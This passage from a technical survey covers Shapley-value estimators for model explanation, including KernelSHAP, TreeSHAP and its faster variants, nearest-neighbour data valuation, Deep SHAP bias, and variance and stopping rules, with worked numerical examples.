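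Other packages use the name KernelSHAP for slightly different estimators. The version in shapiq, another Python library, does not add complements by default, and it lets the user change how often it samples each coalition size. Results from two packages are therefore comparable only if the reader knows the settings as well as the budget.

### The 2017 experiment

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its input features, and the other used only 3 of 100. For each tree they explained a single input and tracked the estimate for one feature as the number of model evaluations grew. They repeated every estimate 200 times and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles.

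KernelSHAP came close to the true Shapley value with fewer evaluations than the sampling method, particularly when it used the lasso. LIME's estimates could settle at a clearly different value because its weights define a different target, so more evaluations would not remove the difference.

The experiment covers only two features, from two inputs and two trees, so it cannot show how large the error is for a typical feature or for other kinds of model. The second tree also suits the lasso very well, because the correct credit is exactly zero for 97 of its 100 features. The sampling method used for comparison was not the best available. It drew separate samples for each feature instead of walking through whole orderings, and it did not pair orderings with their reverses. The result supports regression over that particular method, but does not establish how much of the advantage would remain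 against a better one.

The paper also tested whether people assign credit the way the Shapley value does. In one story, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. In another story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together win $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer, or $5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people about the first story and 52 about the second, and reported that the most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

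One referee of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) thought these cases had been picked to favour the method. In a review on NIPS's page for the paper, the referee described a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless it finds a good match to some pattern. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, while Shapley values may give positive credit to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest. Both answers are defensible. The two short stories do not establish which answer people generally prefer, or test how accurate KernelSHAP is.

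### Disputes over the original proofs

The same referee found the proof of Theorem 2 "incomplete and hastily written". The supplement to the submitted version relied partly on a computer check for up to 10 inputs. As the referee read the code, it confirmed that the regression and the classical formula gave the same credits for one specific model, which does not prove that they agree for all models. The referee also said that the code called several functions whose source was missing.

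The referee also described a check that would have been conclusive for any given n. Both methods multiply the 2ⁿ values of v by fixed coefficients, so if the coefficients match, the methods agree for every game with n players. The referee recommended acceptance and later wrote that the authors had addressed these concerns. Two other complaints were that the paper gave neither a running time for KernelSHAP nor a recommended number of evaluations.

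The SHAP library's notebook is a weak demonstration for a similar reason. It runs the full regression on four features and gets the same credits as the library's main implementation, but the model is linear. An additive function fits a linear model perfectly, so any positive weights would have given the same credits, and the match is no evidence that the kernel is right. The notebook isn't needed as proof, because the 1988 theorem covers every game.

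Van Batenburg's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), re-examines both theorems. He considers the published proof of Theorem 2 still incomplete and supplies a full one, which confirms the result. Theorem 1 has a more serious problem. Young's characterisation requires symmetry as well as efficiency and a form of consistency. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry, arguing that consistency implies it, but Van Batenburg gives a counterexample.

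His counterexample fixes one order of arrival for all games and credits each player with its marginal contribution in that order. All three properties hold. The credits add up to the correct total, absent features get nothing, and a player's credit cannot fall when all of its marginal contributions rise or stay the same, because the credit is one of those contributions. But if v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3, the player who arrives first gets 1 and the other gets 2, although the two are interchangeable. In the running game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives (6, 6, 6). The original argument fails at a step that swaps two players, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

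Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in Theorem 1 is wrong. He gives a case with three possible features, one of them absent from the input, in which the credits add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. The error looks like a misprint, because the weights are for the coalition before the player joins, but the sum runs over coalitions that already include the player. For the grand coalition, the formula includes the factorial of −1.

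Both faults are easy to repair. Van Batenburg corrects the formula, adds a symmetry requirement for the features that are present, restricts consistency to coalitions of those features, and proves that the Shapley values are then the only solution. The faults do not affect KernelSHAP, which depends on the least-squares theorem and not on Theorem 1. But Lundberg and Lee were wrong to claim that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Crediting players in a fixed order satisfies both properties, and the reason to reject it is that it treats identical players differently.

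## Exact algorithms for models of known form, 2018 onwards

KernelSHAP only evaluates the model, whereas exact methods that avoid 2ⁿ evaluations also use the model's formula. For several kinds of model, the value function v is a sum of simple parts. The Shapley value is additive, so one can compute the Shapley values of each part separately and add them.

### Linear models

A linear model has the form f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. With the marginal value function, an absent feature j contributes wⱼ times its mean x̄ⱼ over the background data. When feature i joins a coalition S, only its own term changes:

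v(S with i) − v(S) = wᵢxᵢ − wᵢx̄ᵢ

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

The first line is the same for every S, so averaging over coalitions leaves it unchanged. Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noticing it earlier. They give the constant added to the credits as b, which is correct only if the terms wⱼx̄ⱼ sum to zero. In general, the constant is the average prediction, which is b plus the sum of those terms.

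The formula gives the marginal Shapley values whether or not the features are independent. Chen and colleagues describe a version for the conditional values of correlated features, which assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Its sums run over exponentially many coalitions but do not depend on the input, so one can estimate them once by sampling and reuse them for every prediction.

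### A decision tree, one leaf at a time

A decision tree sends an input left or right at each split until it reaches a leaf, whose value is the prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for such trees and for sums of them. One of the paper's examples is a tree that gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else.

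Suppose this tree splits on fever first and then on cough, and that its training data contain ten patients. Four have both symptoms, one has only a fever, one has only a cough, and four have neither. If a feature is absent, TreeSHAP follows both branches of the split and weights them by the share of training patients who went each way. Half of the patients have a fever, and four-fifths of those also have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms this gives

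- v(none) = 80 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32
- v(fever) = 80 × 0.8 = 64
- v(cough) = 80 × 0.5 = 40
- v(both) = 80

The Shapley values are (32 + 40)/2 = 36 for fever and (8 + 16)/2 = 12 for cough.

With more features, there are too many coalitions to list like this. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains the shortcut by treating a tree as a sum of rules, one per leaf. Each rule returns the leaf's value for inputs that reach the leaf and 0 for all others. It depends only on the features on the path to that leaf, so every other feature is a null player for that rule.

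Within one rule, v is a product. Each feature j on the path supplies a factor oⱼ if it is present and zⱼ if it is absent. The factor oⱼ is 1 if the input passes all of the path's splits on j and 0 otherwise, and zⱼ is the product of the training shares at those splits. When feature i joins a coalition, its factor changes from zᵢ to oᵢ, so its marginal contribution is

leaf value × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × the product of the other features' factors

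The Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so we need just the total of that last product over all coalitions of each size k. This total is the coefficient of yᵏ in the polynomial we get by multiplying (zⱼ + oⱼy) over the other features on the path. If the path has 20 features, the other 19 form 524,288 coalitions, but the polynomial has 20 coefficients.

In the example, only one leaf has a nonzero value. For fever, the polynomial is 0.8 + y, both sizes have weight 1/2, and φ is 80 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 36, as before. If the path also split on a third feature, and the input and half of the training patients passed that split, the polynomial would be (0.8 + y)(0.5 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3y + y², and the weights would be 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3.

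TreeSHAP builds the polynomial as it moves down the tree, multiplying in one factor at each split. If a feature occurs again, the algorithm divides out its old factor and multiplies in the new one. At the leaf, it divides out each feature's factor in turn to get the polynomial for the other features. In a tree of depth D, each division takes about D steps and a path has at most D features. For T trees with L leaves each, the total is of order TLD² steps, compared with TL2ⁿ for a direct calculation. Lundberg and colleagues report a time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

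Sampling takes far longer when the estimates must be precise. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used a kidney disease model with 333 features and required the estimates to have a standard deviation below 1 per cent of the tenth-largest feature's impact. Sampling to that precision would have taken almost two days of processor time for all of the paper's explanations of the model, and more than three years for the interactions between pairs of features.

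### Faster versions and rounding errors

Later algorithms compute the same values in fewer steps. The table gives the order of the number of steps needed to explain P predictions of one tree, where d is the largest number of distinct features on any path:

| Algorithm | Steps |
|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | P L D² |
| Fast TreeSHAP, version 2 | P L D + L D 2ᴰ |
| Linear TreeSHAP | P L D |
| TreeGrad-Shap | P L d |
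| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | P L |

Fast TreeSHAP precomputes a table for each tree. This is worthwhile for many predictions from shallow trees, but the table's size doubles with each level of depth.

Leaves share the upper parts of their paths, so Linear TreeSHAP adds up the polynomials of all leaves below a split before applying the Shapley weights, instead of applying them at every leaf. It pads polynomials that have fewer factors with factors of 1 + y, which represent null players and do not affect the result. It stores each polynomial as its values at fixed points, which makes multiplication and division fast.

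The last step, recovering the weighted sum of coefficients from the stored values, requires inverting a matrix of powers of the fixed points. For deep trees this inversion greatly magnifies rounding errors, so Linear TreeSHAP, though exact in theory, may return badly wrong values on a computer with finite precision. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that the numerical error of Linear TreeSHAP can be up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

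TreeGrad-Shap avoids the inversion by using Owen's average over the joining probability q. For a leaf, this gives

leaf value × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × the average over q of the product of (1 − q)zⱼ + qoⱼ

The product is a polynomial in q of degree at most d − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, gives its exact average from its values at ⌈d/2⌉ specific points. For fever in the example, one point, q = 1/2, is enough. The product there is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and 80 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36.

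Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, use eight quadrature points for every tree, so the work per leaf no longer grows with depth. Eight points are exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features. For longer paths, they report from experiments that the remaining error is smaller than single-precision rounding error. The Adult and California housing models in their benchmarks never have more than 14 distinct features on a path, so those two models do not test this.

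On 12 benchmarks, the new algorithm ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged it into XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP library passes such calculations to XGBoost, so its users will get the faster version too.

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) also uses quadrature and includes tests on much deeper text-classification ensembles, with depths of up to 100. It was two to four times as fast as Linear TreeSHAP and 15 to 30 times as fast as the SHAP library. The tests measured accuracy only by how far the sum of the credits was from the correct total.

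### Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP

All of these algorithms compute path-dependent values, which use the training shares stored in the tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* also describes an algorithm, now usually called interventional TreeSHAP, that computes the marginal Shapley values for a background data set, which can differ considerably from the path-dependent values.

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the input with one background row at a time. At each split, if the input and the row go the same way, so does the algorithm. If they go different ways, it follows both branches and records which one belongs to the input. A leaf is then reachable only by coalitions that contain every feature in some set A, where the path followed the input, and no feature in another set B, where it followed the background row. With a features in A and b in B, the leaf gives each member of A a credit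 of

leaf value × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

Each member of A gets the leaf's value times the probability that, in a random ordering, it comes after the rest of A and before all of B. Each member of B gets −a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)! times the leaf's value. Averaging over B₀ background rows takes time of order T B₀ L.

The ten patients can serve as the background data. Fever and cough each get 40 in a comparison with any of the four patients who have neither symptom. Cough gets all 80 in the comparison with the one patient who has only a fever, and fever gets all 80 in the comparison with the one who has only a cough. Both symptoms get zero in comparisons with the four patients who have both. The average for each symptom is (4 × 40 + 80)/10 = 24, whereas the path-dependent values were 36 and 12.

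The two symptoms are interchangeable in the model and the data, so the unequal values come only from the order of the splits. An equivalent tree that splits on cough first would have path-dependent values of 12 for fever and 36 for cough. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent trees can receive different explanations.

The path-dependent values here also differ from the conditional values they are meant to approximate. Four of the five patients with a cough have a fever, so the true conditional v(cough) is 80 × 0.8 = 64, and the conditional Shapley values are both 24. The fever split comes before the cough split, so the tree stores only the overall share of patients with a fever, and TreeSHAP uses 0.5 instead of 0.8.

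This weakens one of the original arguments for TreeSHAP. Lundberg and colleagues developed it partly to replace the Saabas method, which follows the input's path and credits each split's feature with the change in the average output. They showed that a feature's Saabas credit can fall when the model relies on it more. For example, with equal numbers of patients in all four groups, cough's Saabas credit is 40. If having a cough adds 10 to the score and the new tree splits on cough first, its Saabas credit falls to 25, while its TreeSHAP credit rises from 30 to 35. But fever and cough are independent in those data. With the ten correlated patients, reordering the splits reduces fever's path-dependent credit from 36 to 12 without changing the model's predictions. The consistency guarantee holds for a given v, and the order of the splits changes v.

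The two versions of TreeSHAP measure different things, as the marginal and conditional value functions do, and interventional TreeSHAP is safer for checking what a model uses. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data, so its running time doesn't grow with the number of background rows. This is probably why it is the more widely used version, as Wettenstein and colleagues find.

### Training data for nearest-neighbour models

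Shapley values can also be computed exactly in data valuation. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a query by a vote among the K training examples closest to it. It needs no training, and v(S) depends only on the K members of S nearest to the query. Lyu and Peng (2026) recount in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* that Ruoxi Jia and co-authors showed in 2019 that all n Shapley values can be computed in about n log n steps. Most of that time is spent sorting the examples by distance.

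Let the examples be numbered from nearest (1) to farthest (n), and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if not. Let v(S) be the number of correct labels among the K nearest members of S, divided by K.

Examples i and i + 1 are next to each other in distance, so adding either of them to a coalition without the other displaces the same member, if any. The two results differ only by the examples' own votes, (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K, and only if the coalition has fewer than K members nearer than i. There are i − 1 nearer examples, and under the Shapley weights the number of them in the coalition is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1. The probability that it is below K is therefore min(K, i)/i, which gives the recursion

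φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i

It starts from the farthest example, which gets a vote only if fewer than K others arrive before it. This happens with probability K/n, so φₙ = cₙ/n.

With K = 1 and three examples, the second of which has the wrong label, the Shapley values are φ₃ = 1/3, φ₂ = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and φ₁ = −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. They sum to 1, the accuracy with all three examples. The mislabelled example has a negative value because it lowers the accuracy when it is added after example 3 and before example 1.

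An example's value for a whole test set is the average of its values over the queries. These values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, and an example that is useful to that model may be less useful to another. Even so, analysts often apply the method to features from a pretrained neural network and treat the results as the value of the data in general.

Weighted nearest-neighbour regression, in which closer examples count more, is harder. The prediction is a weighted sum divided by the total weight of the neighbours, which changes with the coalition. The difference between two adjacent examples then depends on which other examples are in the coalition, so the recursion fails. The previous exact algorithm took about nᴷ steps.

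Lyu and Peng group coalitions whose K nearest members have the same total weight. Suppose the weights are whole numbers from 1 to W. Let A be the neighbours' total weight and R the weighted sum of their deviations from the correct answer. The prediction error is R/A, and v(S) = −R²/A² for squared loss. Since A is constant within each group, summing v over the group requires only the sum of R².

In one example, four pairs of neighbours each have a total weight of 3, and their values of R are 0, 5, −4 and 1. Their values of v add up to −(0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9. If the algorithm stores this sum, the sum of R and the number of coalitions for each group, it can update all three when it adds an example, without listing the coalitions. It builds a single set of tables for all examples and subtracts each example in turn, which takes about WK²n steps after sorting.

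With 100,000 synthetic examples and K = 5, this took 8.5 seconds per query. Lyu and Peng then gave permutation sampling the same computing time on real data and compared its ranking with the exact one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 10 queries, τ fell from 0.93 for 150 training examples to 0.34 for 100,000. A better estimator than permutation sampling might produce a ranking closer to the exact one.

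The problem becomes #P-hard, even without weights, if absolute loss replaces squared loss and K grows as a power of n. The sum of R² can be updated from a few totals, but the sum of |R| cannot.

### Kernel models and graph networks

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists exact methods published in 2025 for Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. Both kinds of model can have structure that reduces the number of coalitions.

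A Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of kernel values, each measuring the input's similarity to one training example. Many common kernels are products with one factor per feature. With a fixed baseline, each term in the sum has the same form as a leaf rule in a tree, where each feature contributes one factor if it is present and another if it is absent. The same polynomials therefore give exact Shapley values for Gaussian processes and other models built from such kernels.

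In a graph neural network, the players are the nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. After two layers, the output at a node depends only on nodes at most two links away. If the network's final step adds up the node outputs, v is a sum of small games, one per node. For a molecule of 30 atoms, each with at most 10 atoms within two links, counting itself, these games have at most 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 coalitions in total, compared with about a billion for the whole molecule. This reduction disappears if the graph is densely connected or the network has many layers.

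### Deep SHAP is an approximation

Computing exact Shapley values for general neural networks is #P-hard. Lundberg and Lee proposed a fast approximation called Deep SHAP, which divides the network into components whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as weighted sums, activation functions and maximums, and combines those values from the output back to the inputs.

Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input. For each input to a component, Deep SHAP computes a multiplier by dividing that input's credit by its difference from its reference value. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function with one input, it is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. The algorithm multiplies the multipliers along each path from a feature to the output, adds up these products, and multiplies the total by the feature's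 difference from its reference value.

The running game shows when this works. A ReLU is an activation function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. When x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂, so this network reproduces the running game:

6x₁ + 6 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 6 ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)

When the model's input changes from the reference (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), each ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. Each ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2, and Deep SHAP returns the correct Shapley values, (9, 6, 3).

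Replacing the first ReLU with ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) leaves v and its Shapley values unchanged, because both functions equal x₁x₂ when x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. But the new ReLU's input rises by 3, which makes the multiplier 1/3, and feature 1 accounts for two-thirds of the rise. Deep SHAP returns (10, 5, 3). The total is still 18, but the credits depend on how the network computes the function. The error arises because Deep SHAP uses a single multiplier for the whole change, whereas the effect of adding a feature depends on which others are already present.

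Deep SHAP is exact if the network is linear over all the inputs that the coalitions produce, for instance because no ReLU switches on or off among them. It is also exact if each nonlinear component depends on only one feature. In other cases symmetry may make it exact, as in the first network, but this is not guaranteed. Averaging over many background rows, as later versions do, gives an estimate of the marginal values but does not remove this bias.

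There is little direct evidence on how large the errors are. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP values, computed with KernelSHAP, with LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They erased the pixels that each method indicated would best turn an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, methods closer to Shapley values changed the network's output more. The experiment did not test Deep SHAP or measure errors in φ.

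Chen and colleagues report that DeepLIFT had a larger bias than two alternatives, DASP and ShapNets, in the studies that introduced those alternatives. DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation) represents the effect of a random coalition of each size as a normal distribution and passes its mean and variance through the layers. It needs up to about n² evaluations of the network, while Deep SHAP takes about as much computation as running the network once per background row. ShapNets limit each hidden unit to a few inputs, typically two to four, so that the unit's exact Shapley values are quick to compute. With one hidden layer, the values for the whole network are exact, but such networks predict less accurately than ordinary ones. Deeper ShapNets predict better, but their Shapley values are approximate.

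## Bias, variance and when to stop sampling, 2021

Lundberg and Lee gave no error estimate for KernelSHAP and no guidance on how many evaluations to use. Covert and Lee supplied both, but first examined whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, a question other researchers had raised. Because this is hard to determine for KernelSHAP itself, they built a second estimator that is easier to analyse and compared the two.

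### Solving the exact problem approximately

The solution of the quadratic program depends on a matrix A and a vector b. KernelSHAP estimates both from the sampled coalitions, then solves the resulting approximate program exactly.

Only b depends on v. The entry of A for players i and j is the probability that a coalition drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel contains both. The diagonal entries are 1/2, and the off-diagonal entries all equal one number, which takes about n steps to compute. Covert and Lee therefore use the exact A and estimate only b, which gives an approximate solution to the exact problem. They call this estimator unbiased KernelSHAP.

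In the running game, each of the six intermediate coalitions has a probability of 1/6, which is also its weight in the Shapley kernel. With the exact A, the solution therefore has the same form as before:

xᵢ = 6 + 3 (bᵢ − b̄)

where b̄ is the average of the bᵢ. Take the sample from the KernelSHAP example, {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, with values 6, 0, 0 and 12. The estimate of b is (18, 12, 0)/4 = (4.5, 3, 0), whose average is 2.5, so

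x = (6 + 3 × 2, 6 + 3 × 0.5, 6 − 3 × 2.5) = (12, 7.5, −1.5)

KernelSHAP returned (9.6, 3.6, 4.8) from the same four evaluations, and the true values are (9, 6, 3). The squared error summed over the players is 31.5 for the unbiased version and 9.36 for KernelSHAP. The unbiased version gives player 3 negative credit, although player 3 never lowers the value of a coalition.

### Why only one of them is provably unbiased

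The new estimator is a fixed linear function of the estimated b. The estimate of b is correct on average, so the credits are too. Applying the estimator to one coalition at a time shows this directly:

| Coalition drawn | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| 1, 3 | 12 | −6 | 12 |
| 2, 3 | −6 | 12 | 12 |
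| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 |

An estimate from a larger sample is the average of the corresponding rows. The first four rows, for example, average to (12, 7.5, −1.5).

This argument fails for KernelSHAP because the method inverts a random matrix, the estimate of A. The average of an inverse is generally not the inverse of the average. For example, the inverses of 1 and 3 average to 2/3, but the inverse of their average is 1/2. KernelSHAP also multiplies the inverse by an estimate of b from the same sample, and the average of a product of dependent quantities is generally not the product of their averages. As the sample grows, the estimates of A and b converge to their true values, so both estimators are consistent. Covert and Lee could not prove anything more about KernelSHAP's bias, so they had to measure it.

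Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, conclude that the estimator is not unbiased, on a technicality. At any sample size, there is some probability that the sampled coalitions do not determine a unique solution, so the estimator has no well-defined average. With four draws from the running game, this happens with probability 1/27, when all four come from the same complementary pair, such as {3} and {1, 2}. The probability falls quickly as the sample grows, and the argument does not establish how large the bias is among samples that do have a unique solution.

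### Why estimating A as well reduces the error

Replacing an estimate of A with its exact value can make the result worse, as an additive game shows. If the players are always worth 9, 6 and 3, the same four coalitions now have values 9, 6, 3 and 15. From these, KernelSHAP returns exactly (9, 6, 3), while the unbiased version returns (12, 9.75, −3.75).

Players 1 and 2 each occur in two of the four sampled coalitions and player 3 in only one, which makes player 3's entry in b too small. KernelSHAP corrects for this because the sampled A contains the same imbalance. In an additive game, the sampled b equals the sampled A times φ, so multiplying by the inverse of the sampled A recovers φ. The unbiased version uses the exact A, which would be right if every player occurred in half of the sample, so the small entry lowers its estimate of player 3's value.

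In any game, KernelSHAP's error comes only from the residual, the part of v that an additive function cannot reproduce, whereas the unbiased version's error comes from all of v. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a common framework to show that the main part of each estimator's error depends on the difference between v and a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for v. Least-squares estimators have an implicit surrogate, while the surrogate of unbiased KernelSHAP is zero everywhere.

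The four-coalition sample illustrates this effect but does not prove it, since other samples favour the unbiased version. For example, a sample of only {2} and {3} gives (6, 6, 6) for the unbiased version, with a squared error of 18, and (18, 0, 0) for KernelSHAP, with a squared error of 126. A proper comparison averages over all samples. The squared error averages 234 over the six rows of the table, so the unbiased version's mean squared error with m independent draws is 234/m. For KernelSHAP, the same calculation with residuals in place of v gives about 108/m for large m, so the unbiased version needs about 2.2 times as many samples for the same accuracy in this game.

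Adding 100 to the value of every coalition, including the empty one, leaves φ and KernelSHAP's estimates unchanged. But it raises the mean squared error of the unbiased version from 234/m to 66,234/m, because that version, as Covert and Lee define it, multiplies by the raw values v(S). Subtracting v(none) from every value first avoids this increase and keeps the estimator unbiased.

### What the experiments found

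Covert and Lee first explained one prediction from a census income model 250 times with each estimator. They split the mean squared error into squared bias and variance, treating the result of a much longer run as the true value. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both estimators, and KernelSHAP's variance was much lower.

They then repeated the comparison on 100 predictions from each of three data sets, with 100 runs of 256 samples per prediction. On the census data, the average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version and 0.0007 for KernelSHAP. On the German credit data, the averages were 0.2561 and 0.0002, respectively. KernelSHAP's squared bias rounded to 0.0000 on all three data sets.

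The unbiased version had the larger measured bias, up to 0.0026 on the credit data, but this is an artefact of averaging only 100 runs. The squared distance between the average of 100 runs and the true mean is about one hundredth of the variance. On the credit data the variance was 0.2561, which gives 0.0026. The figures for the other two data sets match in the same way.

The next experiment compared the number of samples each estimator needs to reach the same mean squared error, with and without paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement. The table gives the number for each estimator as a multiple of the lowest in its column:

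| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three models were boosted trees, and the fourth was a logistic regression that predicts breast cancer subtypes from 100 genes. Covert and Lee measured each estimator's variance at 2,048 samples instead of running it until it reached a target. They assumed that variance falls in proportion to 1/m, so the ratios don't depend on the target.

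Pairing made KernelSHAP 9 times as fast on average, with gains ranging from 2.5 to 14 times. It works because it removes a part of v that does not affect the Shapley values. For the unbiased version, pairing reduced the number of samples by a factor of 2 to 3 on three data sets but by a factor of 41 on the credit data. A large constant in v would explain the exception, because pairing cancels any constant. If so, the figure of 17,437 is due more to the failure to subtract that constant than to unbiasedness itself. With pairing in both, the unbiased version still needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as KernelSHAP.

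KernelSHAP is therefore the better choice for explaining a single prediction. Unbiasedness matters more when someone averages many rough estimates, since averaging reduces variance but not bias.

### The same estimator under other names

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, showed that unbiased KernelSHAP does not need a matrix at all. Because the inverse of A also has a known form, the estimate is a weighted sum:

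xᵢ = Δ/n + 2Hₙ₋₁ × the average of (v(S) − v(none)) × (1 − s/n if i is in S, −s/n if not)

The average is over the sampled coalitions, s is the size of S, and Hₙ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). With three players, 2H₂ = 3, which is the factor in the running example. This version subtracts v(none), so adding a constant to v does not affect it.

Maximum sample reuse means that every evaluation updates every player's estimate, positively for members of the coalition and negatively for the others. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses the name for estimators of both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. A single sample can be used for both parts of the Shapley formula if the estimator weights each evaluation by its coefficient in φᵢ divided by the probability of drawing that coalition. With kernel sampling, these weights are the same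 as those in the formula above, so maximum sample reuse and unbiased KernelSHAP are the same estimator, as Fumagalli and colleagues state in their 2026 work on odd estimators.

The equivalence means that maximum sample reuse has the same weakness. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) points out that the formula contains factors that amplify the sampled values. The factor 2Hₙ₋₁ is about 10 for 100 players. In the 2026 benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, with about 100n evaluations, maximum sample reuse had 3 to 690 times the mean squared error of LeverageSHAP, a regression estimator closely related to KernelSHAP. It was no better than permutation sampling on any of the eight value functions.

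### Confidence intervals

The unbiased version's estimate is the average of m independent one-coalition estimates, so its standard deviation is that of a single estimate divided by √m. For player 3 in the running game, a single estimate has variance 105, so the standard deviation after 100 draws is about 1.02. In practice, one estimates the variance from the sample as it grows. By the central limit theorem, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

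Because KernelSHAP is not an average of this kind, Covert and Lee estimate its variance by dividing the sample into batches, running KernelSHAP on each, and measuring how much the results vary. With 16 batches of 128 coalitions, the standard deviation of the estimate from all 2,048 coalitions is about a quarter of the standard deviation between batches. This method requires no additional evaluations, but it assumes that the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of coalitions. Covert and Lee could not prove this, though plots for several predictions on three data sets supported it.

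Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it. For any game that is not additive, KernelSHAP's error multiplied by √m converges to a normal distribution, and they give a formula for its covariance in terms of the regression residuals. An analyst can therefore estimate the standard deviations from one sample, without batches. In a game with four players, they compared the formula with the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates and found close agreement at every sample size from 256 up. That is an easy test, since the game has only 14 intermediate coalitions and even the smallest sample would usually contain all of them. (Guarantees for a finite budget in larger games came from later work.)

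Maleki and colleagues' objection to relying on the central limit theorem applies to these intervals too. If the sample misses a few coalitions with unusual values, the interval will be too narrow. The intervals also cover only the error from sampling coalitions, not error in v.

When the sample contains most of the coalitions, the intervals can instead be too wide. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that once every coalition has been evaluated, the Shapley values are exact and their variance is zero. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates variance by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, still gives a positive variance. If the sample contains a fraction p of the coalitions of a given size, drawn without replacement, the correct variance is about 1 − p times the ordinary bootstrap's estimate.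 At p = 0.9, the ordinary bootstrap overstates the variance about tenfold. Aanes proposes sampling without replacement and using bootstrap methods that include this correction.

### A rule for stopping

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the standard deviation of every player's estimate is less than a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. They suggest t = 0.01.

The true values in the running game range from 3 to 9, so the standard deviation has to fall below 0.06. Player 2 has the largest variance under KernelSHAP, about 54/m, so the rule requires about 15,000 draws, compared with about 29,000 for the unbiased version. Evaluating all eight coalitions would give φ exactly, so the rule is useful only when there are too many coalitions to evaluate.

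Since the standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√m, the same quantities give a forecast:

total samples needed = samples so far × ( largest standard deviation / (t × gap) )²

If the largest standard deviation after 1,000 samples is 5 per cent of the gap and t is 0.01, the forecast is 25,000 samples. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as sampling continued.

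Measuring the error relative to the gap makes the rule independent of the units of v. However, if all players have the same Shapley value, the true gap is zero and the estimated gap shrinks along with the standard deviation, so the rule may never stop the sampling. With t = 0.01, a feature whose value is 1 per cent of the gap can still have a standard deviation as large as its value when sampling stops, so the rule suits a chart of the most important features better than a study of the minor ones.

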